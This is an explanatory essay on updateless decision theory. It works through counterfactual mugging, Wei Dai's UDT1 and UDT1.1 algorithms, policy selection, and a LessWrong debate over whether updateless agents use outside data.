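# Updateless decision algorithms and outside evidence

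## What is updating, and why would anyone decide without it?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know exactly what situation it is in. An agent is anything that takes in information and picks actions, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. On the standard account, the agent first updates, or revises, its probabilities to fit what it has observed, and then takes the action with the best average result under the revised probabilities. Updateless decision theory, which grew out of discussions on the web forum LessWrong in 2009, leaves out the first step, so the agent keeps choosing by the probabilities it started with, whatever it has observed since.

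Some decision theorists propose an algorithm that ignores evidence, even though it seems that such an algorithm ought to lose money to one that uses it. Their main example is a problem in which agents who revise their probabilities have an expected payoff, judged in advance, thousands of dollars lower than that of agents who do not.

An updateless agent fixes its standard for choosing before any data arrives, and nothing it observes afterwards changes that standard. It still receives data, and what it does can depend on that data. A participant on the same forum was therefore only partly right to argue in 2010 that an ordinary algorithm may take in data from anywhere, while an updateless one can read only an internal list of the right decisions. A small bet shows how an agent can keep a fixed standard and still respond to data, and it introduces most of the vocabulary.

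### A bet on a coin

A bag holds two coins, an ordinary one and one with heads on both sides. Someone draws a coin at random, keeps it hidden, tosses it once and tells you how it landed. You may then bet on a second toss of the same coin, winning $10 if it lands heads and losing $20 if it lands tails.

Five things can happen, and decision theorists call each one a possible world. In one world, the coin has two heads and both tosses land heads. This world has probability 1/2. In the other four, the coin is ordinary, and each of the four sequences it can produce has probability 1/8. These probabilities are your prior, which you hold before you observe anything.

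Suppose the first toss lands heads, which excludes two of the five worlds. Updating (also called conditioning, or Bayesian updating) means setting the excluded worlds to probability zero and scaling up the rest until they sum to one. The three remaining worlds had probabilities of 1/2, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to 3/4, so you divide each by 3/4. If the first toss lands tails instead, only two worlds remain, and each goes from 1/8 to 1/2.

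| Coin and tosses | Prior | After heads on the first toss | After tails on the first toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-headed: heads, heads | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Ordinary: heads, heads | 1/8 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Ordinary: heads, tails | 1/8 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Ordinary: tails, heads | 1/8 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Ordinary: tails, tails | 1/8 | 0 | 1/2 |

To get from probabilities to a decision you need some measure of how good each outcome is for you. That measure is utility, and here dollars will do. The expected utility of an action is the average of its utilities across the worlds, with each world weighted by its probability:

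EU(a) = Σ P(w) × U(a, w)

where a is the action and w runs over the worlds. After heads, the second toss lands heads with probability 5/6, so the bet is worth 5/6 × $10 − 1/6 × $20 = $5. After tails you know the coin is the ordinary one, and the bet is worth 1/2 × $10 − 1/2 × $20 = −$5. Leaving the bet is worth nothing either way. So if you update, you take the bet after heads and leave it after tails.

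You can reach the same behaviour without updating. Before the first toss, you can list every policy you might follow, where a policy is a rule that assigns an action to each observation you might make. With two possible observations and two actions, there are four policies, and you can calculate the expected utility of each directly from the prior.

| Policy | Expected utility under the prior |
|---|---|
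| Bet whatever the first toss shows | $2.50 |
| Bet only after heads | $3.75 |
| Bet only after tails | −$1.25 |
| Never bet | $0 |

The $3.75 comes from the three worlds in which you bet under that policy: 1/2 × $10 + 1/8 × $10 − 1/8 × $20. In the other two worlds you don't bet, so you win and lose nothing. You got this result without setting any world's probability to zero or rescaling the rest. The best policy is still to bet after heads and decline after tails, the same choices you reached by updating. It also does better than any policy available to an agent whose choice can't depend on the first toss. That agent would have to bet always or never, and could expect $2.50 at most.

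In the short reference entry *Updateless decision theories*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) treats this agreement as normal. In ordinary problems, an agent that chooses a policy outright behaves the same way as one that updates and then chooses an action. The exceptions are some of the problems called Newcomblike, after a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick discussed in 1969. In these problems, somebody has predicted what the agent will do and acted on the prediction.

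### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes the exception that matters most for updateless decision theory. Omega, a stock character in such puzzles, can predict your decisions and never lies. It comes to your door and says it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks you for $100. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if you are someone who would hand over the $100 after tails. Omega can predict whether you would, even if the coin lands heads and it never asks. Your answer has no other consequences.

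You make a choice only when the coin has landed tails and Omega asks you to pay, so the two policies to compare are paying and refusing.

Take them first from the position you were in before the toss, with heads and tails at 0.5 each. If your policy is to pay, you gain $10,000 on heads and lose $100 on tails:

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

If your policy is to refuse, no money changes hands however the coin lands, so your expected gain is $0. By this calculation, paying is much better.

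You can also calculate the expected values from your actual position, with Omega in front of you and the coin already on tails. Updating gives heads a probability of zero and tails a probability of one. The $10,000 now has no weight, so paying has an expected value of -$100. Refusing still has an expected value of $0, so it is now the better choice.

| | Heads | Tails | Expected gain before the toss | Expected gain after seeing tails |
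|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Updating deleted worlds in the bag of coins example too, but it never caused a conflict like this. When the first toss landed heads, updating deleted the worlds where it had landed tails. This was harmless because nothing you did after heads could change your winnings in those worlds. In Nesov's problem, updating on tails deletes the world where you could get $10,000, and whether you get that money depends on what you would do after tails.

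Nesov rules out the obvious reasons to pay. You hear of the game only after the coin has landed, so you can't commit yourself in advance, for example by signing a contract with a third party under which you forfeit $1,000 if you ever refuse Omega. You will never meet Omega again, so you can't pay to build a reputation with it. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, a quantum coin lands both ways, each in its own branch of reality, and someone who believes this could pay for the sake of the branch where heads came up. Nesov therefore asks readers to assume a coin that lands the same way in practically every branch. So you would be giving up $100 for the sake of a gain that you know did not happen.

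A commenter under the post offered a more everyday version. A lottery company comes to your door selling the last two tickets of a run, at $100 each, one of which must win $10,000. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one on your behalf. It loses, and he asks you for his $100 back. Most people who replied would have paid him, and the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But the replies also brought out reasons to pay that Nesov's problem excludes. You will go on living next door to Bob, and you may want him to do you a similar favour again. The story also does not make clear that Bob would have kept the prize if he expected you not to reimburse him for a losing ticket. Nesov's problem depends on that link, because without it, refusing to pay after a loss would not have lost you the prize had the ticket won.

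*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, a reply from July 2009, opens by calling the problem the "biggest hornet's nest" its author had seen on the forum, then turns to the probabilities used to justify paying Omega. People who would pay calculate an expected gain of $4,950 by giving heads and tails a probability of 0.5 each. Those probabilities come from the coin being fair, which made the two outcomes equally likely until the toss. By the time Omega asks for money, you have heard how the coin landed, and if you update, you no longer have a 0.5 to put into the calculation. The $4,950 figure applies only if you keep choosing by the prior. Nesov ended by asking his readers whether giving up the $100 for a purely counterfactual benefit counts as winning, and people still argue about it.

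### How the idea got its name

Nesov published counterfactual mugging on 19 March 2009, according to *Timeline of decision theory*, a chronology that Issa Rice began. Five months later, on 13 August, Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) set out a decision procedure that pays Omega. Dai said he wrote it because the existing theories kept running into paradoxes. Yudkowsky had a rival theory, timeless decision theory, but Dai saw little hope that he would publish it soon, so he combined ideas already in circulation on the forum with a few new ones. Counterfactual mugging is the post's first worked example, with heads and tails swapped from Nesov's version. Dai points out that the procedure does no explicit Bayesian updating. Possible worlds, which he calls "programs", make no difference to the comparison between choices if the agent's choice cannot affect them, so there is "no need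 to set the probabilities of those programs to 0 and renormalize".

The phrase "updateless decision theory" caught on after the proposal, and it appears in the post only in a note added later at the end. Yudkowsky's entry credits Dai and Nesov jointly with inventing the theory.

Parts of the idea are older than 2009. The *Timeline* lists an email that Dai sent to a mailing list in March 2006 and later described as a "proto-UDT" (UDT is short for updateless decision theory). It also notes that the philosopher David Gauthier argued in 1994 for making decisions by choosing whole policies. A comment under *Counterfactual Mugging* cites a 2007 report by the philosopher Kenny Easwaran that Joshua Von Korff had already come up with much the same problem. The new contributions in 2009 were a puzzle that isolates the effect of updating and, within months, a general procedure built to handle it.

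### Updateful and updateless

The word "updateless" is easy to misread, and people on the forum did so early on. One commenter under Nesov's post took it to mean that you fix your behaviour now and never vary it. Another replied that you can still do different things in different circumstances, and that the idea is to act as your past self would have committed you to act in your current situation. "Bet only after heads" is an updateless choice in this sense because it is chosen using the prior alone, even though it has you bet after heads and not after tails.

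An updateful agent (Yudkowsky's term for the standard kind) chooses actions by expected utility under probabilities it has revised based on its observations. An updateless agent uses its prior to calculate expected utility, whatever it has observed. In the later version of Dai's theory, the agent chooses a whole policy. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) describes that version as an algorithm that finds its best policy before any input arrives, and then only has to look up the action that policy assigns to the input it gets.

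An updateless agent can still learn that the coin landed tails. It has to use that information, because its policy has one entry for being asked for money and might have a different one for being handed some. But the news doesn't change the weights in the sum. *Another attempt to explain UDT*, an informal account from 2010, argues for paying on the grounds that your decision affects both the heads world and the tails world, the two have equal weight, and learning that you are in the tails world doesn't change those weights. So when the agent learns that the coin landed tails, it follows the entry for being asked for money and pays the $100, still giving heads a weight of one half.

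## How does an updateless algorithm choose, and where does outside data enter?

*Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai's 2009 proposal, describes an agent that pays Omega. The agent is a computer program that takes outside data as input. Dai asks you to imagine that you are the decision algorithm of an AI. You can read your own source code, S, and you have a string of bits, X, that represents all of your memories and sensory data. You have to output another string, Y, which is your decision. You can't choose Y by running S to see what it returns, because the question is what S should be.

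Everything the agent learns from the world while it is running arrives in the input X, which includes both its memories and its current perceptions. Nesov once objected that a mapping from inputs to outputs can't describe an agent that acts, sees what happens and then acts again. Dai pointed out that the input contains the agent's entire past, and Nesov accepted that this works. At its second decision, the agent responds to a longer X that includes the first round.

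### World-programs and their histories

To choose between two outputs, Y and Z, the agent considers what would follow if S returned Y instead of Z on input X. Some consequences are immediate. Any program that calls S as a subroutine with input X will get Y back. Other consequences are logical. If a different program always gives the same output as S for the same input, the agent's choice of Y also fixes what that program returns for X, which affects every larger program that uses it. A predictor such as Omega can therefore depend on the agent's choice without anything passing between them.

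Dai treats the physical universe as another program, with S running inside it. The agent doesn't know which program its universe is, so its builder gives it a list of candidate world-programs, P1, P2 and so on, which are the theory's possible worlds. Running a world-program produces an execution history, a complete record of what happens in that world, including anything the agent does there. The builder also supplies a utility function, U, which takes one history for each program on the list and returns a single number for the whole set.

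The agent still needs a way to predict which histories would result from each output. Even with the full source code of a world-program, it may be unable to work out how the program will run, perhaps because Omega's predictor is too complicated to trace. Dai therefore assumes a "mathematical intuition", a subroutine that estimates how likely each set of histories would be for each possible output. He left its workings as an open problem, and it is debatable whether its estimates should count as new evidence.

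| Part of the design | What it is | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| S | The agent's own source code | The builder |
| P1, P2, … | The world-programs the agent cares about | The builder |
| U | The utility of a set of histories, one per world-program | The builder |
| Mathematical intuition | A method for estimating which histories would follow from an output | The builder |
| X | Memories and sensory data | The world, while the agent is running |
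| Y | The decision | The agent's calculation |

Dai wrote counterfactual mugging as a short program of this kind. Dai's version swaps Nesov's heads and tails, and the description here swaps them back. The program takes the result of the coin toss and gives the agent a starting balance of $100. If the coin landed tails, the program calls S with the input "tails" and subtracts $100 if S decides to pay. If the coin landed heads, the program runs Omega's predictor on S and the input "tails", and adds $10,000 if it predicts that S would pay. The agent's utility is half its final balance after heads plus half its final balance after tails.

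The starting balance adds $100 to the value of both paying and refusing, so paying is still better by $4,950 if Omega predicts perfectly. Paying can also be better if Omega predicts imperfectly. Paying costs the agent $100 in the tails world and raises the chance of a $10,000 prize in the heads world. The two worlds have equal weight, so paying is better whenever it raises the probability that Omega predicts payment by more than one percentage point.

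The heads half of the program never calls S with the input "heads". Its result depends on what S does with the input "tails", even though nobody in the heads world gives S that input, so the agent can't ignore the heads world once it has seen tails.

### Choosing a single output

McAllister gives an exact formula for this first version of the theory, which Dai later named UDT1. On receiving X, the algorithm calculates the following sum for every output Y that it could produce, and returns the output with the highest result:

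EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

E is a sequence of histories, one for each world-program, and the sum runs over all the sequences that the algorithm treats as possible. M is the mathematical intuition. M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the world-programs would run exactly as E describes if the algorithm returned Y on receiving X.

M is the probability of E if the rule "answer Y to X" is true of the agent, not the probability of E after the agent has updated on X. The rule can be true of you in a world where you never receive X. For example, "If someone asked me for $100, I would pay" can be true of you on a day when nobody asks, and in counterfactual mugging Omega gives you $10,000 on such a day because it is true. X therefore identifies the question that Y would answer, without ruling out worlds where nobody asks it.

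For counterfactual mugging with a perfect predictor, M("tails", pay, E) is one for the sequence in which you end with $10,100 in the heads world and nothing in the tails world, and zero for every other sequence. The utility of that sequence is 0.5 × $10,100 + 0.5 × $0, so paying scores $5,050. Every sequence E contains a history for each world, so the heads world is part of every term of the sum, whatever input the agent has received.

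McAllister also requires the values of M to add up to one across all sequences, for each choice of X and Y. This is a normal requirement for probabilities, since one of the sequences has to happen. It isn't the rescaling an updating agent does after setting some worlds to zero.

The prior is harder to find in the formula, because Dai's design has no separate part for it. *UDT agents as deontologists*, a forum post from June 2010, locates it inside the utility function. In the standard case, U has this form:

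U(E1, E2, …) = Σ pr(Pi) × ui(Ei)

Each world-program Pi has a probability, pr(Pi), and its own utility function, ui, which depends only on what happens in that world. In the coin example, each of the two worlds has probability 1/2. The builder fixes U when creating the agent, and so fixes the probabilities too. A UDT1 agent has no step for revising them after it sees tails.

U contains probabilities about which world-program describes reality, and M contains probabilities about how the world-programs would run. Dai also allowed for agents whose utility function doesn't split up world by world, such as an agent that values an event in one world more if it doesn't happen in another. The formula above was added to the 2010 post after Nesov objected that the post had overlooked such agents. It may be impossible to extract a prior for them as a separate list of numbers, but their builder still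 fixes U in advance.

### Two copies who have to choose differently

In February 2010, Dai reported a problem that UDT1 seemed to get wrong. Omega tells you that you are one of two identical copies, numbered 1 and 2, and that your number is 1. Each copy chooses option A or option B, and they can't talk to each other. Each gets $10 if they choose different options and nothing if they choose the same one.

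Only the number distinguishes the copies, and each copy learns it from outside. If the copies ignored their numbers, they would have to follow the same rule, and the best they could do would be to choose at random. They would then differ half the time and get $5 each on average. If they use their numbers, they can get $10 each every time. So the data in X is worth $5 to each copy, even though the agent never updates.

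UDT1 has trouble making use of it. On receiving the input 1, the algorithm has to compare the outputs A and B, and the comparison depends on what copy 2 would do in each case. If copy 2 is assumed to do the same as copy 1, because both run the same code, then A and B both lead to the copies matching, and both score nothing. If copy 2 is instead assumed to do the opposite, then A and B both lead to the copies differing and score equally well, so UDT1 may as well choose A. Copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so neither copy gets any money.

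Dai's solution, UDT1.1, is to compare whole policies before looking at the input. There are four.

| Copy 1 chooses | Copy 2 chooses | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

The last two policies tie, so UDT1.1 takes whichever comes earlier in its list. The copies have the same code and go through the same list, so they settle on the same policy, which assigns A to copy 1 and B to copy 2. Each copy then looks up its own number in the policy to find its output. UDT1 also had to break a tie, but between single outputs, so both copies broke it the same way and chose A.

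The same fault can occur with one agent and a simulation. Someone tosses a coin, shows you how it landed and lets you choose between $10 and $20. They also simulate what you would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and they give you nothing if the two choices differ. Suppose that, whichever side UDT1 sees, it expects that it would have taken the $10 after seeing the other. Taking the $20 would then earn it nothing, so it takes the $10 in both cases, and both expectations are correct. UDT1.1 compares "always take $10", "always take $20" and the two policies that choose differently after heads and tails, and it takes the $20.

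McAllister replied that UDT1 could also solve the problem of the copies if it had a suitable mathematical intuition. Suppose M leads copy 1 to expect that copy 2 will choose B whatever happens, and leads copy 2 to expect that copy 1 will choose A whatever happens. Copy 1 then calculates that A will earn them $20 together and B will earn them nothing, so it chooses A. Copy 2 chooses B by the same kind of calculation. Both expectations are correct, and both copies get paid.

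Nesov called this cheating, because McAllister had picked the intuition to fit an answer everyone already knew. By the same method, you could get an agent to choose anything at all, including the worst option available. McAllister then proposed some conditions that don't mention the right answer:

- M must be certain about which histories follow from each output.
- The agent must get the payoff that M led it to expect.
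- If someone forced one copy to change its output and left the other copy alone, the result must be what M predicted for that change.

Only two intuitions satisfy all of these, and with either of them the copies choose differently.

This answers the charge of cheating fairly well, at least for this problem, but it doesn't explain how an agent would come to have one of the two intuitions and not the other. Nesov thought certainty was too much to ask, since copy 1 can't tell from the problem whether it should be the one that chooses A. Dai thought something would have to treat the copies differently, and he couldn't see anything in UDT1 that would. McAllister wasn't optimistic that the conditions would work in other problems. The formula for UDT1 does allow the right answer, but only if the mathematical intuition has already solved the coordination problem. UDT1.1 needs only a fixed order in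 which to go through the policies.

Copies running UDT1.1 can rely on each other to find the same policy because they have the same source code and preferences. When Dai proposed UDT1.1, he said that he didn't know how to extend the method to agents with different preferences, and he suspected that the general problem might have no solution.

### Choosing the policy and applying it

In McAllister's version of UDT1.1, the algorithm has a set of policies that it might be following. For each policy f, it calculates:

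EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

M(f, E) is now the probability that the world-programs would run as E describes if the algorithm followed the policy f. The algorithm finds the policy f\* with the highest expected utility. When it receives X, it returns f\*(X), the output that f\* assigns to X.

The algorithm first compares policies without using its input. Outside data enters only afterward, when the algorithm looks up f\*(X). In the bag of coins bet, for example, the algorithm bets if the input is heads and declines if it is tails, but the input does not change the expected utility of any of the four policies.

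The algorithm can choose its policy before or after it receives the data, X, and the result is the same because the calculation doesn't use X. In Dai's description of UDT1.1, the algorithm receives X, sets it aside, works out the best policy and then applies that policy to X. In McAllister's description, the algorithm works out the best policy, f\*, first, and if it remembers f\*, it never has to repeat the calculation.

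*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, a later paper from 2023, uses this separation to define "updateless". Its diagrams of cause and effect include the agent's decision rule, or policy, and a theory is updateless if it selects that rule without conditioning on the observation. The definition leaves open how a theory works out the consequences of a choice. The paper distinguishes three ways of doing that, each with an updateless and an updateful form, which makes six theories.

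*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) calls choosing a whole policy "policy selection" and gives a simple argument for it. An agent that selects policies can always behave like one that updates, because the updating agent's behaviour is one of the policies it compares, but the reverse isn't always true. So if the two disagree, the policy selector must have found a policy that is better under the prior, which is the standard it uses. Someone who has just lost $100 to Omega may want a different standard, and the argument doesn't give them a reason to accept this one.

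A policy can also randomise between actions. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) defines a policy as a function that gives a probability distribution over actions for each possible observation. Under that definition, "toss a coin whatever your number is" counts as a policy for the two copies, though "A if you are 1, B if you are 2" still beats it. In that paper, the ex ante optimal policy is the one with the highest expected utility before any observation.

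### Why nobody writes out the table

A policy written out in full is a lookup table with one entry for each possible observation. For a single coin toss, the table has only two entries. But suppose an agent makes ten observations, each with two possible results, and then has to answer yes or no. The table now needs 2^10, or 1,024, entries, one for each possible sequence of observations. Each entry can be yes or no, so there are 2^1,024 possible tables, a number with 309 digits. A computer that scored a trillion tables a second would need more than 10^288 years to score them all.

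The table also grows if the agent has to answer more often. If it answers after each of the ten observations, it needs 2 entries for the first answer, 4 for the second and so on up to 1,024 for the tenth, for a total of 2,046. This count assumes that the record doesn't include the agent's earlier answers.

Most problems have a shortcut. In the bag of coins bet, what you do after heads doesn't affect your winnings after tails, so you can score the two entries separately. Betting after heads adds $3.75 to your expected winnings and betting after tails subtracts $1.25, which gives $2.50 for always betting. When a problem splits up like this, an agent with 1,024 entries and two possible answers for each can choose the better answer for every entry with 2,048 calculations. It can do even less work if it waits for the observation and fills in only the entry it needs. This shortcut doesn't work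 with the two copies, because the value of A for copy 1 depends on the entry for copy 2.

The agent can also store a policy as a rule. The one-line rule "Answer yes if at least six of the ten results were heads" determines all 1,024 entries. Dai described his algorithm as a search through every possibility only to keep the explanation simple, and he expected a real one to use a cleverer method. In his post he also applied the design to an agent that guesses the colours of balls drawn from an urn, and suggested that the agent could generate guessing rules at random and keep one that scored well.

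McAllister raised the more basic difficulty that an agent can't limit how much it will one day remember, so there may be infinitely many inputs and policies. A search through all the policies would never finish, and there might be no best one. Nesov answered that the formula defines what makes a decision optimal and isn't a method for calculating one. An agent can usually find an approximation, and get closer with more computing power. This reading of the formula seems right, but it leaves the practical problem unsolved. *UDT1.01*, a later series of forum posts, tries to adapt the theory to agents with limited computing power.

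It may also be impossible to list all the inputs in advance. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that the theory makes sense only if the agent's earlier self can foresee every possible situation. This isn't a problem if the prior already contains all the possibilities, as standard Bayesian theory assumes. But a real agent may meet a situation it never considered, and its table would have no entry for it.

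In the comments under *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai, who was looking for a decision algorithm that would never need special exceptions, suggested one based on a hypothetical lookup table. On receiving an input X, the algorithm would work out what its creator would have entered for X, given enough time and computing power to write a giant table of the best output for every input the algorithm might meet. It would then return that entry. Dai thought of the table as the ideal, which an actual program would approximate as well as it could. X would determine which entry the program worked out, but the creator's preferences and beliefs at the time of writing would determine what the entry was.

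The rule pays in counterfactual mugging, since a creator who writes the program before Omega makes its prediction expects to gain from a program that pays. One commenter asked what would happen if Omega had made its prediction before the creator started work. If the creator follows causal decision theory, which counts only the effects that a choice can cause, the creator would put "refuse" in the table, because nothing written there could change the prediction. Dai agreed that the program wouldn't pay in that case. Another commenter objected that human creators run on brains and not on decision theories. Dai replied that one AI can create another, and that for a human creator the program could use an approximation made up of several possible decision theories, priors and utility functions. He added that he was exploring the implications of the idea and didn't claim that it was a good way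 to design an AI.

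## Does an updateless algorithm consult only an internal list of right decisions?

McAllister wrote the June 2010 post *UDT agents as deontologists* to make sense of an agent that pays Omega. He could easily see why someone would build one, since a builder who doesn't yet know how the coin will land expects to gain from a program that pays. He found it harder to understand what the agent itself could be thinking when it knows that the coin landed tails and gives up $100 for nothing. He admitted that this meant treating a program like a person, but he thought it was worthwhile if people hoped to use UDT to work out what they should do themselves.

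He described three possibilities. One is that the agent regards all possible worlds as equally real and sees itself as acting in all of them at once. Only the weights its builder gave them set one world apart from another. Paying then makes one real world slightly worse and another much better. McAllister thought, but wasn't sure, that Dai held roughly this view.

Or the agent might believe that only one world is actual but still care about the others as much as it did at the start. After paying, it would be happy that Omega gave it $10,000 in a world that could have happened but didn't.

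McAllister wanted to develop a third picture, in which the agent believes in one actual world and cares about no other. Even in that world, it cares only whether its action is right, not what follows from it. "Right" means scoring highest on an evaluating function that the builder installed. He called this agent a deontologist, the philosophical term for someone who judges actions by duties or rules rather than by their results.

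The deontologist agent learns that the coin landed tails, and from then on it regards the heads world as impossible. But the evaluating function still gives heads a weight of one half. For this agent, that weight is now only a number in the formula that defines rightness, and no longer a belief about the coin.

### A mugging for utility

McAllister concluded that nobody can truly mug this agent. He borrowed the idea of a "true" version from Yudkowsky, who had replaced the years in prison in the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle about cooperation, with payoffs that stand for everything the players care about. In a true counterfactual mugging, Omega would ask the agent to give up utility instead of money. McAllister's deontologist can't do that, because it gets all the utility it could hope for from doing the right thing, and since it follows UDT, it always does the right thing. Losing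 $100 therefore doesn't reduce its utility.

One reader asked whether this made a decision correct just by defining it as correct. Another imagined an agent that always takes the first option it hears about but has humanlike feelings about the outcome. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it expects you to leave a second box behind. Whether the imagined agent gets the million depends on which option it hears about first, but it will still be happy if it does. An agent therefore need not choose according to how it values the results.

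That reply seems right, and UDT's own utility function supports it. The function usually has a separate part for each world, which measures how well things go there. Suppose Omega asks for 100 units of that measure after tails and offers 10,000 after heads. The UDT agent gives up the 100 units because doing so raises the weighted total for both worlds by 4,950, but this leaves it 100 units worse off in the tails world, which is the actual one. McAllister's agent avoids this loss only because McAllister uses "utility" to mean the rightness of the act instead of how well things go in a world. He is free to describe the agent that way, but Omega can still leave it worse off in the actual world.

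### The argument from data sources

Nesov complained in the comments that calling a decision "right" has "no explanatory power" and gives no help in designing a decision algorithm. Another participant answered that the word does explain something, because it tells you where an algorithm gets its data. The argument went like this:

1. An algorithm may take in data from any source, internal or external.
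2. An algorithm that cares only whether a decision is right can take in data from just one source, an internal list of the decisions that it should take.
3. So an algorithm that is concerned only with doing right is updateless.

McAllister's post makes no claim about data sources, so this argument was the commenter's own.

The opening premise is true, but it is also true of updateless algorithms. Dai's design takes memories and sensory data as input, and he set no limit on what that input could include. So the argument depends on the premise about the list.

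That premise could mean two things. The list might contain plain instructions, such as "pay". An agent with such a list would have only one source of data, because nothing it observed could change what it did. UDT doesn't produce agents like this, and they would do badly. In the bag of coins bet, such an agent would have to bet always or never. Facing Omega with "pay" on its list, it would try to hand over $100 even after heads, when Omega had come to give it money.

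Alternatively, each entry might have a condition, such as "if the coin lands tails and Omega asks, pay". UDT1.1 chooses a list of this kind. To use it, the agent has to hear from Omega that the coin landed tails, then find the entry whose condition fits. It can't choose an entry without that outside information, so on this reading the premise that it consults only an internal list is false.

The commenter could have claimed more carefully that the list is the agent's only source on what is right, and that the agent uses outside data only to find where to look in the list. That claim is much closer to the truth about UDT, but it doesn't establish the conclusion, because an agent that updates can also have such a list.

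Another participant in the thread made a similar mistake, writing that a deontologist must follow "a function that does not depend on states of the world", but a fixed function can still give different outputs for different inputs.

### Adding one

Nesov replied to the data-source argument in a single sentence, writing that the right thing for the increment algorithm is to output its parameter increased by one. Given 4, for example, it outputs 5. The algorithm needs a number from outside every time it runs. It has no list of answers, and no list could be long enough to cover every whole number. You can still say that it does the right thing, as long as "right" means adding one.

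The commenter took this for agreement and told Nesov that he had finally got it. A third participant explained that Nesov meant the opposite. Nesov's example was an algorithm that isn't updateless, and you can say that it does something because that is the right thing to do just as easily as you can say so of an updateless one.

The increment algorithm is not quite an ideal example, because it has no probabilities to update or leave unchanged. An ordinary updateful agent is a better example. You could say that the right action for that agent is the one with the highest expected utility under its revised probabilities. In this sense, it can be as devoted to doing right as McAllister's deontologist. But it also reads everything it can and updates on all of it, so the conclusion of the data-source argument is false.

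The third participant raised another objection, that the commenter made it sound as if McAllister had turned UDT into a "GLUT" (forum slang for a giant lookup table), when he had only proposed a new interpretation of the same algorithm. The third participant's reading of the post is fair. McAllister's agent evaluates actions by a computation that considers worlds the agent believes to be impossible, while a finished table contains only the results. An agent that used the table would act the same way, if the table could be stored, but you couldn't tell from the entry "if tails, pay" which probabilities had been used to produce it.

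The commenter later apologised for their tone and withdrew their posts. They said they weren't sure whether they had misunderstood the subject or lacked the standing to disagree with Nesov about it.

### A list for an agent that updates

Suppose someone lists in advance what an updateful agent and an updateless agent would do in counterfactual mugging. To fill in the updateful agent's entry for tails, the writer assigns heads a probability of zero, so the entry is "refuse". For the updateless agent, the writer keeps the probability of heads at one half, so the entry is "pay".

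Both lists exist before the toss. Once the coin has landed, both agents receive the same information, find the matching entry and follow it. You couldn't tell the agents apart by their input data alone. In the bag of coins bet, their lists are also identical.

Someone can prepare an updateful agent's list ahead of time, even though updating is a response to evidence. *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, a short forum note, treats updating as part of a recipe for making decisions, and you can work through the recipe for data you haven't received yet. Before anyone tosses the coin from the bag, you can work out what you would believe after heads and write down what you would do then. Whether a list fixed in advance is updateful depends on the probabilities used to calculate each entry.

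However, if the updateful agent can write its own list before the toss and force itself to follow it, it would write "pay", because it still gives heads and tails equal weight. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz discusses this kind of commitment, which some philosophers call binding, in connection with Newcomb's problem. He says it is uncontroversial that you should bind yourself to take only the closed box if you can do so before the predictor makes its prediction. This turns your future self into an automaton that carries out your plan and no longer decides based on its own information and goals.

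An updateless agent acts like that automaton even though no one has bound it. The updateful agent's list in the example above shows what that agent would choose after each observation if it were still free to choose. In Nesov's problem the agent is still free, because it hears about the game only after the coin has landed.

### Kant and Mill

The commenter illustrated the argument with two moral philosophers. Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative is, roughly, to act only in ways you could want everyone to act. The commenter said it "purports to be updateless". Kant doesn't care how much technology or how many people a society has, because he thinks a priori considerations, which don't rest on experience, settle what to do in every conceivable situation. John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, cares about how things turn out and, according to the commenter, refuses to predict what kinds of action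 will be good. So an algorithm described as "concerned only with doing right" could be Kant's but not Mill's.

The description of Kant is partly fair. No discovery about the world would have led him to replace the categorical imperative with a different test, and he held that lying is always wrong. But you can't apply the test without facts. Suppose you want to get a loan by falsely promising to repay it. If everyone made such promises, nobody would lend and your plan would fail, so the imperative forbids it. To work this out, you have to know that you are asking for a loan, that you don't mean to repay it, and how lending works. Kant acknowledged in his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that people need judgement sharpened by experience to apply moral laws.

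A fixed moral test also differs from a fixed prior. The categorical imperative contains no probabilities, so Kant had none to revise or keep. Other duties do involve probabilities, and some require updating. For example, a juror may think it is right to convict only if the evidence makes the defendant's guilt almost certain. Even if she cares only about doing her duty, that duty requires her to revise her estimate of the defendant's guilt as she hears the witnesses.

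The commenter was less fair to Mill. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill took up the objection that nobody has time to calculate the consequences of an action before acting. He answered that people have had all of human history to learn how actions tend to turn out. He pointed out that sailors take the *Nautical Almanac* with them, with the calculations already done, instead of working out the astronomy at sea. So Mill's model of moral life includes a table prepared in advance, and a sailor needs outside data, such as the date, to find the right line in it. Mill differs from an updateless agent in that he expected people to go on improving their moral rules as they learned more.

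UDT is hard to classify as either consequentialist or deontological. *Deontology for Consequentialists*, a forum post from January 2010, gives the basic assumption of consequentialism as "The rightness of something depends on what happens subsequently." Nothing good happens after you pay Omega, because you receive the $10,000 only if the coin landed heads, and in that case you don't pay. By this definition, an agent that pays isn't a consequentialist. But UDT is closer to Mill's thinking than to Kant's, because it chooses its policy by adding up results, including those in worlds the agent has since ruled out.

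One participant thought McAllister's idea was the same as rule utilitarianism, which judges actions by whether they follow rules that have good results. This seems a better comparison than Kant or Mill, because it separates the builder's reasons from the agent's. But unlike a short list of commandments, a policy can have a different entry for every observation, including the observation that the fate of the world depends on a lie.

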